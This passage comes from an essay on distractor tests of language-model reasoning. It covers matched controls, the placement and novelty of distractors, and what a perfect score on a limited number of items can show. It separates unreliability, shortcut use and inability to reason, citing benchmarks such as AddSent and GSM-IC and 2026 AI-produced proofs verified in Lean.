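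Another weakness of these tests is that ignoring the added material is always right, so a model that had learned to discard any sentence that looked out of place would pass all of them. A tester can catch such a model by pairing each distractor with a similar addition that does change the answer. In another of Hickendorff's problems, Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and buys a box with 3 DVDs for 24 euros. She has 148 − 24 = 124 euros left, and the 3 is irrelevant. If she instead buys 3 boxes for 24 euros each, she has 148 − 72 = 76 euros left. A model that always ignores the 3 gets the first version right and the second wrong, while one that always uses it does the opposite. Only a model that responds to what the 3 refers to can get both right consistently.

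Varying the distractor's position helps prevent a model from passing by learning where the distractor usually appears. Using new kinds of distractor, written after the model's training ended, makes it less likely that the model has learned to expect them. The tester should also show that the distractors can cause errors, for instance by trying them on a weaker model that solves the clean problems. If every model or person that can solve the clean problems also solves the altered ones, passing the altered ones is very weak evidence of reasoning.

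The number of items limits what a perfect score can show. If a model's true error rate is *e*, its chance of making no errors on *n* independent items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 100 items is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, which could matter a lot to someone who processes thousands of invoices. Items from shared templates count for less here too.

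### Unreliable, using a shortcut, or unable to reason

People draw three conclusions from failed distractor tests, and each needs different evidence. The most modest is that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of problem. This conclusion requires valid distractors and a drop in accuracy larger than the variation between runs and between templates. It doesn't require knowing why the model failed. It is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can read invoices that also list last month's prices, provided that the test items resemble those invoices.

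To show that the model uses a particular shortcut, a tester must predict both its score and its individual answers. The wrong answers should be the ones that the shortcut would give, a matched filler should not produce them, and moving or removing the cue should change them. AddSent comes close to meeting these conditions. Nearly all the new errors on it came from the added sentence, and the retrained model failed again when the sentence moved. RUFF's evidence that decoder-only models repeat the most recent pronoun is fairly good, though it would be stronger with a filler control. The evidence is weaker for GSM-IC, where some of the wrong calculations in the published examples never use the distractor's number.

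The claim that a model can't reason goes much further, because it implies that the model would fail even under favourable conditions. To support it, a tester would have to show that the failures persist when the model has time to write out its working, a calculator for the sums, a familiar answer format and a clear warning about irrelevant facts. The tester would also have to show that people find the same problems unambiguous, and that reasoning is no better than other explanations for the model's successes on tasks that seem to require it. No distractor test meets this standard. The closest evidence comes from the small models of 2024 that kept using NoOp clauses after eight examples of ignoring them, but it supports only a claim about those models and that kind of clause.

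If the claim is about AI systems in general, it also conflicts with proofs that AI models produced in 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *The Mathocalypse*, published the same month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, the proof introduces a completely new construction. Both proofs exist in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line.

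A model could not have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had found them. It also could not have guessed its way through, because Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow. Finding such a proof also requires choosing a few useful facts from a vast number of true but irrelevant ones, which is a much harder version of the choice that GSM-DC tests. Even if the model works by combining learned patterns, combining them into a new and correct proof of a famous conjecture counts as reasoning.

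The proofs don't show that the earlier test results were wrong. The systems that produced the proofs are far stronger than code-davinci-002 or Llama-3-8B, and a success in 2026 is weak evidence of what a model could do in 2022 or 2024.

They also give little evidence of how often the new systems make mistakes. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a November report in The Quantum Insider, describes how a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved another open conjecture on the third day of a run. A run that long leaves room for many false starts, but a proof checker can discard them all, and one correct proof is enough to settle a conjecture. Someone who asks a model to total an invoice usually gets a single answer that nothing has checked. A system that can prove new theorems could still be unreliable at that task, or fall back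 on a shortcut when the problem looks routine.
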